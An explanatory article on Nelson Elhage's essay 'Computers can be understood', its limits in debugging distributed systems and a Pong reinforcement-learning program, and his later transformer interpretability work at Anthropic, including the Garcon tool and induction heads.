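# Nelson Elhage's "Computers can be understood" and the interpretability of neural networks

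## What does "Computers can be understood" say?

*Computers can be understood* is an essay about software engineering that the programmer Nelson Elhage published on his blog, Made of Bugs, on 16 February 2020. Elhage writes that he approaches nearly all his work with the belief that almost any question about a computer system has an answer that a person can understand and can find with enough patient digging. On the blog's home page, he lists the essay among his favourites and calls this belief a key aspect of his personal philosophy.

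Elhage credits much of his ease with low-level code to his first job, at Ksplice, a start-up that applied security updates to the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) without a reboot. Oracle (2011) announced in July of that year that it had bought the company. In StaffEng's *Nelson Elhage*, an interview from April 2020, he recalls staying for one year after the sale. From late 2012 he worked at the payments company Stripe, first on infrastructure, then on tools for its programmers and on Sorbet, which checks Ruby code for type errors. He had left Stripe by the time of that interview, and he later joined the AI company Anthropic to help reverse engineer language models, working out how they function by inspection and experiment. In *Disassembling and building developer tools, with Nelson Elhage*, a podcast from shortly after he joined, he told the host, Beyang Liu, that his new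 colleagues took much the same attitude to their models as he took to software.

Those models are neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns input numbers into output numbers. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure starts from random values and adjusts them little by little, over many examples, until the outputs are good. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its learned weights carry out. The 2020 essay discusses software that people wrote, not neural networks, and its argument has to hold for that software first.

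### Layers

An abstraction layer is a level of a computer system that people can use without knowing how the level below it works. Elhage's example is a modern web application. The transistors are at the bottom. The next layers up are the micro-architecture, which is the internal design of a particular processor, and then the instruction set, which is the list of commands the processor accepts. These are followed by the operating system's kernel, the libraries and compilers that programs rely on, the web browser, its JavaScript engine and the JavaScript libraries. The code that the application's own programmers wrote is at the top, and loading it calls on further services across the network.

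Julia Evans, a programmer who worked with Elhage at Stripe, shows in *You can be a kernel hacker!* (2014) how knowledge of a lower layer can help with debugging. Suppose a Python program fails to read a file it should read. However tangled its code is, the program has to open files through requests to the kernel, called system calls. A tool named strace prints these calls as the program makes them, so the programmer can see which file the program tried to open without reading the Python code.

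Elhage concedes early on that no single human understands every layer of such a stack. He concludes that, although nobody will learn every detail, anyone can understand each layer at some level of abstraction, and any particular layer as deeply as a purpose requires. Many programmers instead conclude that they should treat whatever lies beneath their own code as a black box. Elhage's claim is much more modest than his title. It also rests on the assumption that a typical question requires deep knowledge of only a few layers at once. If a fault required expert knowledge of all the layers together, the method would fail, or at least one person using it would.

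### Four claims

Elhage makes four claims without separating them. They rest on different premises, and only some of them might be true of a given system.

Elhage holds that every behaviour of a computer, at every layer of the system, has a logical cause that people can understand. The hardware follows strict rules at each tick of its clock and is mostly deterministic, so the same state and input lead to the same result. Each layer above the hardware is also mostly reproducible, given the layer beneath it. Behaviour that seems senseless at one layer therefore tends to make sense in terms of the layer below.

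Evans tells a story in *So you want to be a wizard* that illustrates this. A client program was waiting 40 milliseconds for a reply from a server on the same machine, which is far too long. She was tempted to blame Ruby, the language the client was written in. A recording of the network traffic showed the client sending the first part of its request, pausing for 40 milliseconds and then sending the rest. The cause was in a lower layer, TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. TCP on the server was delaying its acknowledgement of the first packet, while TCP on the client was holding back the second packet until that acknowledgement arrived. Each delay is an optimisation that makes sense on its own. Evans and her colleagues changed one setting and the pause disappeared.

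Determinism supports less than Elhage infers from it, though. It guarantees that a behaviour has a cause, but not that the cause is short enough for a person to hold in mind. If a deterministic program had a billion parts that each contributed a little to every output, a full record of its execution would contain the cause of any result but wouldn't help a person understand it. Ordinary software is seldom this hard to understand, because people wrote each layer and had to understand at least their own piece of it.

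Elhage next claims that a determined person can find the cause, and he gives three ways to do it. Much modern software is open source, so an engineer can read the implementation. For an application that uses the Ruby on Rails framework, stores its data in MySQL and runs on a Linux server, every relevant piece of software is open. The first closed layer is likely to be the processor, but engineers can use its documentation, since Intel publishes thousands of pages on how its chips behave. When source code and documentation aren't enough, engineers can reverse engineer the system. Google's security team Project Zero worked out how Intel's Haswell processors implement the branch predictor, the circuit that guesses which way a program will go at a branch. Other security engineers have pieced together and documented internals of Apple's macOS.

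Elhage says he could not do such projects nearly as efficiently. He takes them as proof that the work is possible for someone who wants the answer badly enough, and that often someone else has already done it and published the results. Two successes by people at the top of their field are weak evidence for a claim about "essentially any question", especially since he chose them because they succeeded. Most of the support for the claim comes from the more ordinary routes, because the source code for the systems most programmers use is available to read.

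Elhage acts daily on his belief that computers can be understood. When he writes anything substantial on top of a library, he nearly always keeps a copy of its source on his laptop, and he reads it when the library behaves strangely or the documentation doesn't answer a question. He admits that engineers who get their answers this way, himself included, risk undervaluing documentation and can be worse than average at writing it.

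Elhage also claims that computer systems tend to have a core of rules, smaller than the full list of their behaviours, that generates or at least organises those behaviours. If a system were only a collection of special cases, being able to read its source would help little. Learning the core means building a mental model, a small internal picture of the system's parts and rules that lets a person predict what it will do.

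His example is bash, the program that interprets typed commands on many Linux machines. Beginners pick up its quoting habits as folklore: put quotation marks here, never there. Elhage had written a great many bash scripts before he stepped back and read how bash processes a line. It rewrites the line in a fixed series of phases before it runs anything. In GNU's *Shell Expansions*, a page of the bash manual, the order is:

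1. brace expansion, which turns a pattern such as {1..3} into 1 2 3;
2. the expansion of tildes, variables and arithmetic, and the substitution of commands by their output, all in one pass from left to right;
3. word splitting, which breaks the results into separate words, normally at spaces;
4. filename expansion, which replaces a pattern such as *.txt with the names of matching files;
5. quote removal.

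The order of the steps in that list explains several puzzles. Suppose the variable f holds the name "my notes.txt", and a script runs the delete command rm on $f without quotation marks. Bash first replaces the variable with the name and then splits the result at the space, so rm looks for two files, "my" and "notes.txt". Double quotes around $f prevent the splitting, and bash removes them at the end. {1..$n} does not count up to n because bash looks for number ranges before it puts in the value of n. Quotation marks stored inside a variable don't protect anything, because quote removal takes away only marks from the original line, and bash treats marks that come from a variable's value as ordinary characters.

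Elhage concedes that learning the phases did not save him from memorising trivia, and arguably added to it. But the phases gave him a framework that made the trivia easier to remember and let him reason about lines of code he had never seen before.

Models of this kind are often wrong at first, and the errors are useful. Evans once saw a computer swapping, or moving data from memory to disk, although it had 16 gigabytes of memory free. She had thought that computers swap only when they run out of memory. But Linux can set a memory limit for a group of programs, and one group had reached its limit while the machine as a whole had plenty. She kept her model and added this exception.

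Elhage states the remaining claim most cautiously, saying he "tends to believe" that learning such cores is worth the effort. In his experience, the trickiest bugs span several layers, and a team needs somebody who can move between them. Security work requires the same skill. In the C language's specification, the result of writing past the end of a buffer is simply "undefined behavior", but an attacker wants to know what the compiler, the libraries and the hardware actually do next. In the podcast with Liu, Elhage recalls finding a flaw in KVM, Linux's system for running virtual machines, and writing a program that broke out of a virtual machine and ran code on the host. He also says in the podcast that at Stripe, where he wrote no kernel code, knowing the lower layers made many bugs relatively easy to find.

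All of this is testimony from someone who enjoys digging into systems, with no comparison group. The benefit also depends on staying with the same system. In Uses This' *Nelson Elhage*, an interview from his Stripe years, he says he prefers Linux to other environments largely because he has become so good at debugging it. Someone who changed platforms every year would benefit much less. Elhage acknowledges that the effort can be wasted, and gives examples in the essay's list of pitfalls and in a follow-up he published six days later.

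### From one crash back to its cause

A model that predicts behaviour can also be used to reason backwards from behaviour to its cause. Elhage calls the extreme case single-shot debugging, which means finding the cause of a fault from one observation, such as a single crash report.

His illustration concerns a field that holds NULL. In C, the language of the Linux kernel, a field in a record often contains the memory address of some other piece of data, and NULL is the special value that means "no address". A program that tries to follow NULL will normally crash. Elhage gives the reasoning as a few muttered half-sentences. At full length it goes roughly like this:

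1. The crash report includes a stack trace, a list of the functions that were in progress when the program stopped. It leads to a line of code that follows the address in a certain field, so that field must have held NULL.
2. Fields do not change by themselves. Some code must have stored the NULL there earlier.
3. A search of the source finds exactly three places that set the field.
4. Each of the three stores a value that some other code passes to it. The programmer checks what that other code can pass, and finds that only the first and third places could ever receive a NULL. The second drops out.
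5. The same question now moves one step back: who calls those two places with NULL, and under what conditions? Other details in the report, such as the value of a neighbouring field, may be possible on one path and impossible on the other. The hunt ends at code that hands over NULL where the rest of the program counts on a real address.

This chain of reasoning works only if the search finds every piece of code that can change the field, including code that reaches it indirectly. The inference that some code stored the NULL also assumes that memory keeps what programs put in it. In one of Elhage's favourite stories from his own debugging, that assumption failed because a single bit had flipped on his desktop computer. He found the flipped bit, but to do so he had to understand how libraries, kernel, filesystem and hardware interact.

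The report often doesn't identify a single cause. The reasoning is still useful because it replaces "why did it crash?" with a narrower question, such as "does this function ever receive NULL during start-up?" The programmer can answer that with a debugger or one extra print statement, then use the answer to correct their mental model.

Kernel engineers routinely work this way. Elhage has seen threads on the Linux kernel's mailing list in which a developer posts a single crash log and a few senior maintainers work together to find the bug by matching the processor's register contents against the compiled code. While at Oracle, he also talked to engineers on Solaris, another operating system, who had apparently set an explicit goal of finding the cause of every kernel crash from a single report of it.

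They pursued it with elaborate tools for recording and dissecting crashes, as well as hard thinking. Cantrill's *Postmortem Object Type Identification* describes a technique he implemented for the Solaris kernel. A dump of a C program's memory is mostly raw bytes, with no labels to mark which bytes form which kind of object. This makes it hard to diagnose a crash caused by one part of a program overwriting another part's data, because the crash happens in the code that uses the overwritten data, and the clue to the code at fault may be the adjacent object in memory. Cantrill's method identifies the types of objects in the dump automatically, so that an engineer can reason about a system that is no longer running.

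Elhage found the Solaris story inspiring. The story is second-hand, and it includes the engineers' target but no figure for how often they met it. It still shows that people with long experience of a large, complex system thought the target was worth building tools for.

Backward reasoning suits kernels for two reasons that do not apply to most software. First, there is often no alternative, because the machine may be unable to continue after a kernel crash, and before virtual machines became common, a dump or log might be the only evidence anyone would get. Second, a kernel has little beneath it. Its developers mostly need to understand the compiled code and the hardware, whereas anyone who writes programs on top of the kernel always has more layers to understand. Elhage adds that backward reasoning works less well as a system becomes more complex and less deterministic. He thinks this partly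 explains why engineers who run programs spread over many machines now put so much effort into "observability", the continuous collection of data about what a system is doing.

### Where a beginner starts

By 2020 Elhage had about two decades of practice, and he worries in the essay that readers will think the belief holds only for people with his experience. He advises them to cultivate curiosity by asking how a system works and why its makers built it that way. He also suggests that they ask "How would I have built this library?" and note where they can't answer. He tells them to read the source code of software they depend on, such as a web framework like Django or the implementation of Python itself, much of whose standard library is written in Python, though they don't have to understand all of it at once, or ever.

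He calls this a compounding skill, because each system a person has studied supplies patterns to try on the next. This works only if new systems resemble old ones, as they mostly do in software, because programmers learn from one another and reuse the same designs.

Elhage holds up Evans as a public model of the attitude, and says that her wizard talk mirrors many of his ideas. She gave the talk in 2017, before he wrote his essay, at a conference for engineers who keep large systems running. Her opening joke is that the trouble with becoming a wizard is that "computers are not magic", a phrase Elhage uses as a heading in his essay. He also recommends *You can be a kernel hacker!*, her account of how she found her way into kernel development. In it, she decides to find out how Linux lists the contents of a directory. Using livegrep, a code-search tool that Elhage wrote, she finds the function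 responsible and follows it to a second one, where she gets stuck. She admits that the code makes no sense to her, but is still glad she looked. By the end of the post, she has come to see kernel developers as people who worked hard at it for a long time, rather than as wizards.

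## Where did Elhage find that detailed understanding fails?

Elhage first warned about his approach in the original essay on Made of Bugs. He had recently tried to set up a single web endpoint on Amazon Lambda, a service that runs customers' code without requiring them to manage a server. He had never used Lambda, but he was confident that he could have copied one of the many tutorials and adjusted it by trial and error in about 30 minutes. Instead he started from scratch and insisted on understanding each component. By his rough count, any task on Amazon's cloud means joining about 15 complicated products. He gave up with 30 tabs of documentation open and an endpoint that returned a server error whatever he tried.

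Elhage thinks he would have come to understand Lambda well with more time and patience. But he only wanted a working endpoint, and he ended up with neither the endpoint nor the understanding. He warns that it is easy to go from believing that software can be understood to needing to understand it. He is uncomfortable in a system until he knows, at least roughly, how all its parts fit together.

The same habit leads him to use hard methods when easy ones would do. He has often spent days isolating a bug in a library, only to find that its maintainers had already fixed it and his team was using an old version. He has also pored over memory dumps and machine instructions to explain a crash, while a colleague found a debug build, reproduced the crash there and used an ordinary debugger. When he wrote about tracing a memory leak through raw memory images, several readers asked why he hadn't tried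 a standard leak detector first. He had found the bug, and he isn't certain that the detector would have, but he accepts the criticism of his instincts. He advises upgrading the library, opening the debugger or adapting a working example before trying anything harder.

In each of these cases an answer existed and Elhage could probably have found it, so the cases challenge only his belief that the learning is worth the effort. In his follow-up post, he goes further and describes four kinds of system where he had found detailed understanding impossible, impractical or a waste of time.

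### Servers, mud and browsers

A distributed system is a set of programs that run on several machines and exchange messages. One machine can fail while the rest keep running, and the network can lose, delay or reorder messages. Reliable systems therefore run several copies of each service and retry failed requests. In Elhage's example, a database server crashes and its client hangs when it should stop waiting and try a healthy server. An engineer can look for the cause of the crash or fix the client so that the crash matters less.

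When software crashed at Stripe, Elhage's instinct was to find out why. He read unfamiliar C++ code, searched logs and tracked down kernel bugs. He found a fair number of causes, but the work was slow and unreliable, and many of the failures remained unexplained. One obstacle was the amount of code, since even a fairly simple cloud system can depend on half a dozen large packages that other people wrote.

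The other obstacle undermines his claim that a determined person can find the cause. Each machine follows its rules, but the result depends on the order in which messages arrive, which is effectively random. Ten messages from ten processes can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders, and a busy server may be exchanging messages with thousands of processes. Unless somebody recorded the order, an engineer working backwards from the crash has far too many possible histories to check.

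Elhage came to think that his time was usually better spent improving how the system responds to a failure. Engineers can adjust timeouts and retries, add health checks, provide a fallback or remove the dependency. These measures add complexity and faults of their own, but a system needs some of them anyway to be more reliable than any one of its servers. With them in place, the team can replace a machine after a one-off crash and investigate only if it happens again.

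This works best when failures are independent. If a malformed request crashes one server and the client retries it on the next, the retries can crash every server, and someone has to find out what is wrong with the request. Elhage allows for this, since a team can still investigate a process that keeps failing in the same way.

His second case is the "big ball of mud", a system that has grown so fast, under so many competing demands, that it has lost its internal logic. He takes this case from the engineer Will Larson, whose *reasoning about big balls of mud* gives an example. A company's engineers say that every change to their data passes through a permanent log. But the rule has a few caveats and some exceptions for speed, and two products bypassed it to meet a launch date. After enough exceptions, nobody can rely on the rule. Larson calls a detailed mental model of such a system a trap,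 because an engineer can keep refining it and still be wrong.

Elhage agrees, and for systems like this he gives up his claim about a small core of rules. Their features work almost by chance, often through special interactions between distant parts of the code. He recommends what he calls empirical methods, which means studying the system as it runs. To check a comment that some case can never happen, an engineer can add a line that records the case whenever it occurs, deploy the change and count the records. Mental models still help to suggest hypotheses, but the engineer has to test each one before relying on it. Larson would use the same observations to repair the system. People who are willing to rebuild a core for a ball of mud can do so by his method, which is to choose one property to restore, observe the behaviour it concerns, and move the code over to it step by step.

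Elhage's third case is the errors that web pages report from their users' browsers. An engineer could usually trace one of these errors to an outdated browser, an extension that inserts its own code into the page, an ad blocker that removes a script, or a broken cache. But a given error may appear only once or twice, and three new ones will have arrived by the time the engineer has explained it, so finding the causes isn't worth the effort. Elhage would instead group similar errors, investigate only the groups that are frequent or growing, and release changes gradually while watching the error rate. He admits that he has less experience with this case than with the others, but browser makers, who have a similar problem, also rely on experiments and statistics.

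### Two hundred lines of Pong

The deep learning case comes from a three-month sabbatical a few years before the essay. Elhage was interested in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he wrote a small actor-critic program to play Pong on an emulated Atari console. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current position. Training compares that estimate with the reward that follows. If the reward is higher than the estimate, training makes the actor more likely to repeat its moves, and if it is lower, less likely. Training also uses the comparison to make the critic's estimates more accurate. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had shown that a method of this kind could learn many Atari games on one machine with an ordinary processor, so the project was reasonable for an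 amateur.

Elhage's program improved slowly for a while, then diverged, with its parameters growing towards infinity. The program was only about 200 lines long, but he spent months, on and off, trying to debug it. He added more and more charts, and went through the parameters and gradients step by step. (A gradient is the set of numbers that determines which way the training procedure adjusts each parameter.) He hoped to find the first moment something went wrong and deduce the cause from there, much as a kernel engineer works back from a crash report.

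He eventually found the bug, mostly by accident. The code that fed frames of the game into the training step was off by one, so the frames were misaligned. Once he fixed this, the network learned much better and for much longer.

By his account, the network was so good at learning that it could extract a signal even from misaligned frames, until the bad data ruined the training. This is plausible for Pong because the ball and paddles move only a little between frames, so a frame that is one step out still shows roughly where the ball is and which way the paddle should move. Training strengthens any pattern that helps, whether or not the programmer meant to pair those frames with those moves.

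It also suggests why his search failed. The misalignment was probably there from the first update, so there was no later point where training went wrong for him to find. Each gradient could have been calculated correctly from the wrong data. In the kernel example, the NULL came from one of three places in the source, whereas in Pong every update had contributed a little to the final weights.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had described the same problem in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), where he warned that training "fails silently". A programmer might mirror images to get more training data but forget to swap left and right in the labels. The network can still do well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored images and reverse its answers for them.

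Silent faults remain common in professional software. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of large language models. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) kept falling. In one case, the software that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of weight matrices in all 32 of the model's "experts", which are sub-networks that handle different inputs. The matrices were square, so the swap did not change their shape. The loss started at 17.08 instead of the 1.48 expected from a correct load, but it still fell, and the run passed the tests for stable training.

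An AI coding agent first noticed that fault by reading the conversion code, as Elhage's original essay recommends. Of the 61 diagnoses, 50 traced the problem to the code responsible. Engineers can evidently understand training code in detail when they can compare each part with a trusted reference. Elhage had no such reference for his Pong program. He had only charts of a process, and he didn't know how it should unfold.

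### Keeping the search small

He settled on an approach that avoids most of the search. He recommends starting with the simplest version of a program that works and changing one small thing at a time. If the program stops working, the latest change is probably the cause. He advises anyone reimplementing a published method to first find the original code and match its behaviour as closely as possible. Friends who worked professionally in deep learning gave him similar advice.

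He also insists on strict checks of the data and the code that handles it. Ordinary engineering works on that code because it is ordinary software, but errors become very hard to trace once they enter the network. Karpathy suggests displaying the network's exact input immediately before it goes in. For Pong, that could mean showing each frame beside the move and reward paired with it, which might have exposed the misalignment in an afternoon.

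Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, offers some evidence for checking early. His tool runs 18 quick tests on a model before training. On 191 models of kinds it had not been run on before, it caught 78% of the silent bugs he had planted, compared with 48% for a monitor that, roughly as Elhage did, watches training as it runs. But testing the model alone could have caught only 3 of 28 real bugs from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Many real faults are in the surrounding code, such as the training loop and the data pipeline, so testing the model does not replace checking the data.

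Changing one thing at a time has weaknesses too. It requires a way to tell whether the program still works, and a rising score isn't enough, since the score of Elhage's faulty program also rose for a while. A known score from someone else's working code is a much better standard. The method also depends on quick results. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Matthew Rahtz observes that trying things works better than careful thought when feedback is rapid. Careful reasoning becomes more useful as experiments get slower, because an engineer whose runs each take ten hours can test one guess a night and have nothing to show after a week.

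### The training code and the trained network

Elhage generalises from Pong, writing that nobody really understands why deep learning systems work and that trying to understand their behaviour too closely is the wrong approach, especially for a novice. He conflates debugging the code that trains a network with explaining what the trained network computes.

The Pong story is evidence about the difficulty of debugging. The fault was in code Elhage had written himself, and he could describe it in one sentence once he found it. The hard part was tracing the symptom to its cause. He never tried to work out how the trained network tracked the ball or decided when to move the paddle, so his months of frustration are little evidence of whether a person could. Correct training code doesn't settle that question either, because it can produce a network whose workings nobody can describe. Elhage later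 wrote in *Transformers for software engineers*, on Made of Bugs, that researchers can trace every step of a trained model's execution but still have to extract an algorithm that people can follow.

Elhage remarks that nobody understands why deep learning works, and this lack of understanding makes it harder both to debug training and to interpret the trained network. A programmer who sees poor results can't easily tell a bug from a bad setting without a theory of what training should do. A researcher who doesn't know why training arrives at one solution over another has little idea in advance of what to look for inside the network.

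The remark is still largely true, though less so than in 2020. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that theory plays little role in everyday practice and that people found today's training methods largely by trial and error, but they argue that a theory is emerging. With the right scaling rules, for example, engineers can choose the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one. But the theory they expect would mostly predict overall quantities, such as how the error falls during training. They leave the particular mechanisms inside a trained network to mechanistic interpretability, so even an excellent theory of training might not explain how a given network plays Pong.

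Elhage notes that many of the systems in his four cases involve several machines and different versions of the same software, and that many people keep changing them, so detailed knowledge soon goes out of date. A 200-line deep learning program by one author has none of these features. Deep learning is on his list because the training procedure can partly compensate for a programmer's mistake and so hide it.

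Elhage still thinks engineers need the detailed understanding he argued for in the first essay, but he thinks they need experiment too, because a good model of a system suggests which measurements to make, and the measurements then correct the model. He sees learning each approach as one step in becoming a senior engineer, and learning when to switch between them or combine them as a further step. He says he is still getting better at that further step.

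## How did Elhage apply a programmer's habits to neural networks?

Around the spring of 2021, about a year after he advised against trying to understand deep learning systems too closely, Elhage joined Anthropic's interpretability team, where his job was to do so. In *Some thoughts on GitHub Copilot* (2021), a July issue of his newsletter Musings on computer systems, he mentions working on language-generation models there. His work still involved debugging. In *A Cursed Bug*, on Made of Bugs, he writes that a company training language models on large distributed systems keeps running into rare, new faults, and that he often enjoys them as "a good murder mystery". He has since moved to Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the first and largest stage of a model's training.

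### A binary without source code

In *Transformers for software engineers*, his April 2022 post on Made of Bugs, Elhage compares a trained model to a large unknown binary, a program in the machine code that a processor runs, without its source code. An engineer can inspect every number in either one. In a model, those numbers are the weights and the activations, the intermediate values it computes from a particular input. But the engineer has to recover the algorithm and name what the numbers represent.

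His colleague Chris Olah worked the comparison out in more detail in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), drawing partly on conversations with Elhage. A network's weights correspond to a program's binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, its activations to the computer's memory, and its features to the program's variables. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a car in an image, that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations.

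Olah considers finding the features the central task. A reader can't understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are. Someone reverse engineering a binary sees only memory, and has to work out which bytes make up a variable before working out what it holds. Similarly, a weight in a network only describes how one activation affects another, so nobody can interpret the weight without first interpreting those activations.

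He also uses the comparison to argue that the task is feasible. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with input size, so nobody could understand the network by trying them all. The same is true of most programs, but engineers can still understand them because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. The weights are a finite description too. They may number in the hundreds of billions, but Olah points out that a compiled operating system is also very large and people can often understand one eventually.

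This last step is weaker than the rest. Programmers wrote the operating system using variables that made sense to them, so a reverse engineer knows in advance that a sensible division of the memory exists. Training determined the network's weights, and nothing guarantees that the network's activations divide into parts a person would recognise. Olah acknowledges that many individual neurons don't correspond to any single understandable property. He also finds "feature" hard to define. The usual definition leaves out features that humans don't understand, so he prefers to define features as whatever independent units a network's representation can be divided into.

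### A data structure with two operations

The models are transformers, the neural network design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely that token is to come next. Elhage writes out most of a transformer in the programming language Rust, using the dimensions of OpenAI's GPT-3.

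For each token in the text, GPT-3 keeps a vector of 12,288 numbers. The vector starts as an entry in a lookup table, called the embedding. Each of the model's 96 layers then adds something to it. At the end, the model compares the vector with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary to get the scores. Anthropic's researchers call the running vector the residual stream.

Elhage thinks of it as an "opaque data structure". In programming, this means a structure whose contents other code can't touch directly and has to reach through a fixed set of operations. The residual stream has two:

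- A query takes the dot product of the state with another vector: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which gives a single number.
- An update adds another vector to the state.

In a made-up example, a model's state is the four numbers (3, 1, −1, 1), and the direction q = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) represents "this text is in French". A query with q gives 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the feature is present with strength 2. A later component responds by recording "the next word is probably French" along the direction w = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). It multiplies w by 2 and adds the result, (1, −1, 1, −1), to the state, which becomes (4, 0, 0, 0). A query with w gave 0 before the update and now gives 2. A query with q still gives 2, because q and w are at right angles.

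All four coordinates changed, but the state still holds the information about French and has gained a second feature. Someone who looked only at the coordinates would see one large number and three zeros, and might well conclude that the state held only one feature.

The component in this example is a neuron. Each of Elhage's neurons makes a query, applies a simple function to the answer (one common choice replaces negative numbers with zero), and adds its own output vector in proportion to the result. Neurons make up the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, the second half of every layer. GPT-3 has 49,152 of them per layer, or about 4.7 million in all. Elhage remarks that each neuron is almost trivial and that the complexity comes entirely from adding up their effects.

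The first half of each layer consists of attention heads, the only components that move information from one token's position to another. GPT-3 has 96 in each layer. At every position, a head extracts three short vectors from the state, called the query, key and value. Each is a list of 128 readings like the one above. The head takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at that position and every earlier one. It converts the results into shares that add up to 1, mixes the values in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the current state. Researchers say that a head "attends to" the positions with large shares. Elhage suggests that programmers can think of the matrices that extract the three vectors as being like accessor functions, which fetch particular fields from an object, and the matrix that writes the result back as being like a setter.

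The opacity arises because layers read from the stream and write to it only through matrices of learned weights. Someone could rotate every state vector and adjust every matrix to match, which would change the numbers throughout without changing the output. The architecture therefore gives no coordinate a special role, and the team says that the residual stream has no privileged basis. A privileged basis is a set of coordinates that carry special meaning, so they are worth inspecting individually. Neurons do have one, because the simple function acts on each neuron separately.

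A structure like this may also hold more features than it has coordinates, which researchers call superposition. Only 12,288 directions in GPT-3's stream can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and his colleagues suspected that transformers use these extra directions, which would add some noise to each query.

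### A debugger for models

Programmers use a debugger to stop a program at a chosen line and view or change the contents of its memory. Elhage built the team an equivalent for neural networks, called *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It gives names to points inside a model, such as the neurons of its fifth layer. A researcher writes a short function, attaches it to one of these points and runs the model on some text. The function can save the activations or replace them, for example by setting one neuron to zero so the researcher can see how the output changes.

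The largest models don't fit on one computer, so the tools that researchers used on small models couldn't inspect their internals. Garcon keeps track of which machine holds which part of the model. Saving every activation would produce enormous amounts of data, so Garcon saves only what the researcher requests. A function attached to the model can go through millions of passages and keep only the ten that activate each neuron most. Garcon added only about 1,000 lines of code to Anthropic's existing systems, and by the end of 2021 the team was using it for essentially all its interpretability work.

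### A model written out as a sum

Garcon came out alongside the team's first paper, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Elhage is the first of its 25 authors, but the ideas grew out of a year of conversations among four of them. Olah drafted the text and discovered the best-known mechanism it describes. Elhage found neurons that seemed to erase information from the residual stream, which encouraged the team to think of the stream as a channel through which layers communicate. He also created the small models that the paper analyzes.

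These models follow Elhage's rule from his Pong project of starting with the simplest version that works. They have at most two layers and no neurons, only attention heads. The simplest has no layers. It scores the possible next tokens directly from the current token's vector, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

With one layer of heads, each component still only adds to the stream, so the team could multiply out the whole model into a sum. If one leaves out details such as normalisation and the encoding of position, the scores for the token after position i are:

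scores(i) = U E t(i) + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · U Mₕ E t(j)

The symbols have these meanings:

- t(i) is the token at position i, written as a vector with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else.
- E is the embedding matrix, which turns a token into a state vector.
- U is the unembedding matrix, which turns a state vector into scores.
- h runs over the attention heads, and j over the positions up to and including i.
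- Aₕ(i, j) is the share of its attention that head h gives to position j when it is working at position i.
- Mₕ is the product of head h's value and output matrices. It determines what the head writes after attending to a token.

The term U E t(i) is the direct path, which is the same as the model with no layers. Each head adds one more term. Researchers can study each term separately, and every term begins and ends with tokens, which people can read. Each head also separates into two parts, which the team calls circuits. One determines where the head attends, and the other determines what effect a token has once the head attends to it. More generally, a circuit is a group of features or components, joined by weights, that together carry out an identifiable computation.

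The formula explains some mistakes that would look senseless from the model's output alone. Suppose a head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At "in" or "at", the head attends back to "keep", which raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". But what the head writes depends only on "keep", not on whether the current word is "in" or "at", so it must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The team often found such errors in the weights and called them bugs.

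It is debatable whether this amounts to understanding the model, and Elhage and colleagues discuss the question. The model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the table of one head's effects has around 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compare their understanding to knowing what it means to query a large database. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but nobody could hold the contents in mind. Elhage's 2020 claim that systems have a small core of rules holds for how this model works, but not for most of what it has learned.

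Two layers allow something closer to a real algorithm. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and, some way further on, "Mr" again. Two heads in successive layers can combine to predict "Dursley":

1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token at every position and copies information about it into the stream. The position of "Dursley" now holds a record that the token before it was "Mr".
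2. At the second "Mr", a head in the second layer forms a query that matches positions whose previous token was "Mr". Its keys include what the first-layer head wrote, so the position of "Dursley" gets a high score.
3. The second-layer head attends to that position and raises the score of the token it finds there, "Dursley".

The second-layer head is called an induction head. A one-layer model can't do this, because its key at "Dursley" would contain nothing about the word before it. To check the explanation, the team gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which words usually follow one another don't help with random tokens, but the induction heads still attended to the right places in the earlier copies.

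The paper also contained a software bug. To measure how strongly each pair of heads was connected, the team's own library reordered a product of matrices as a shortcut, which is valid for computing eigenvalues but not for the measure of size they were using. The wrong quantity happened to respond strongly to the connection an induction head needs and to filter out others. The resulting diagram looked plausible and unusually tidy, which hid the mistake, as a good-looking result had with the misaligned Pong frames. The corrected diagram keeps the main connection and adds more, including a head that attends to the last several tokens and feeds two of the induction heads.

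The paper's larger weakness was that the team had made little progress on MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Olah returned to the framework in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2025), a collection of informal notes. He explains that in 2021 the team had no way to extract features from superposition, so it described heads indirectly, through the eigenvalues of their matrices. With features available, he can describe the heads more simply. A copying head turns a feature X into "say X". A previous-token head turns X into "the previous token was X". An induction head matches X at the current position with "the previous token was X" at an earlier one, then copies what it finds. The original account of induction heads still holds, and describing them in terms of features also suits larger models.

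### The coordinates that should have been ordinary

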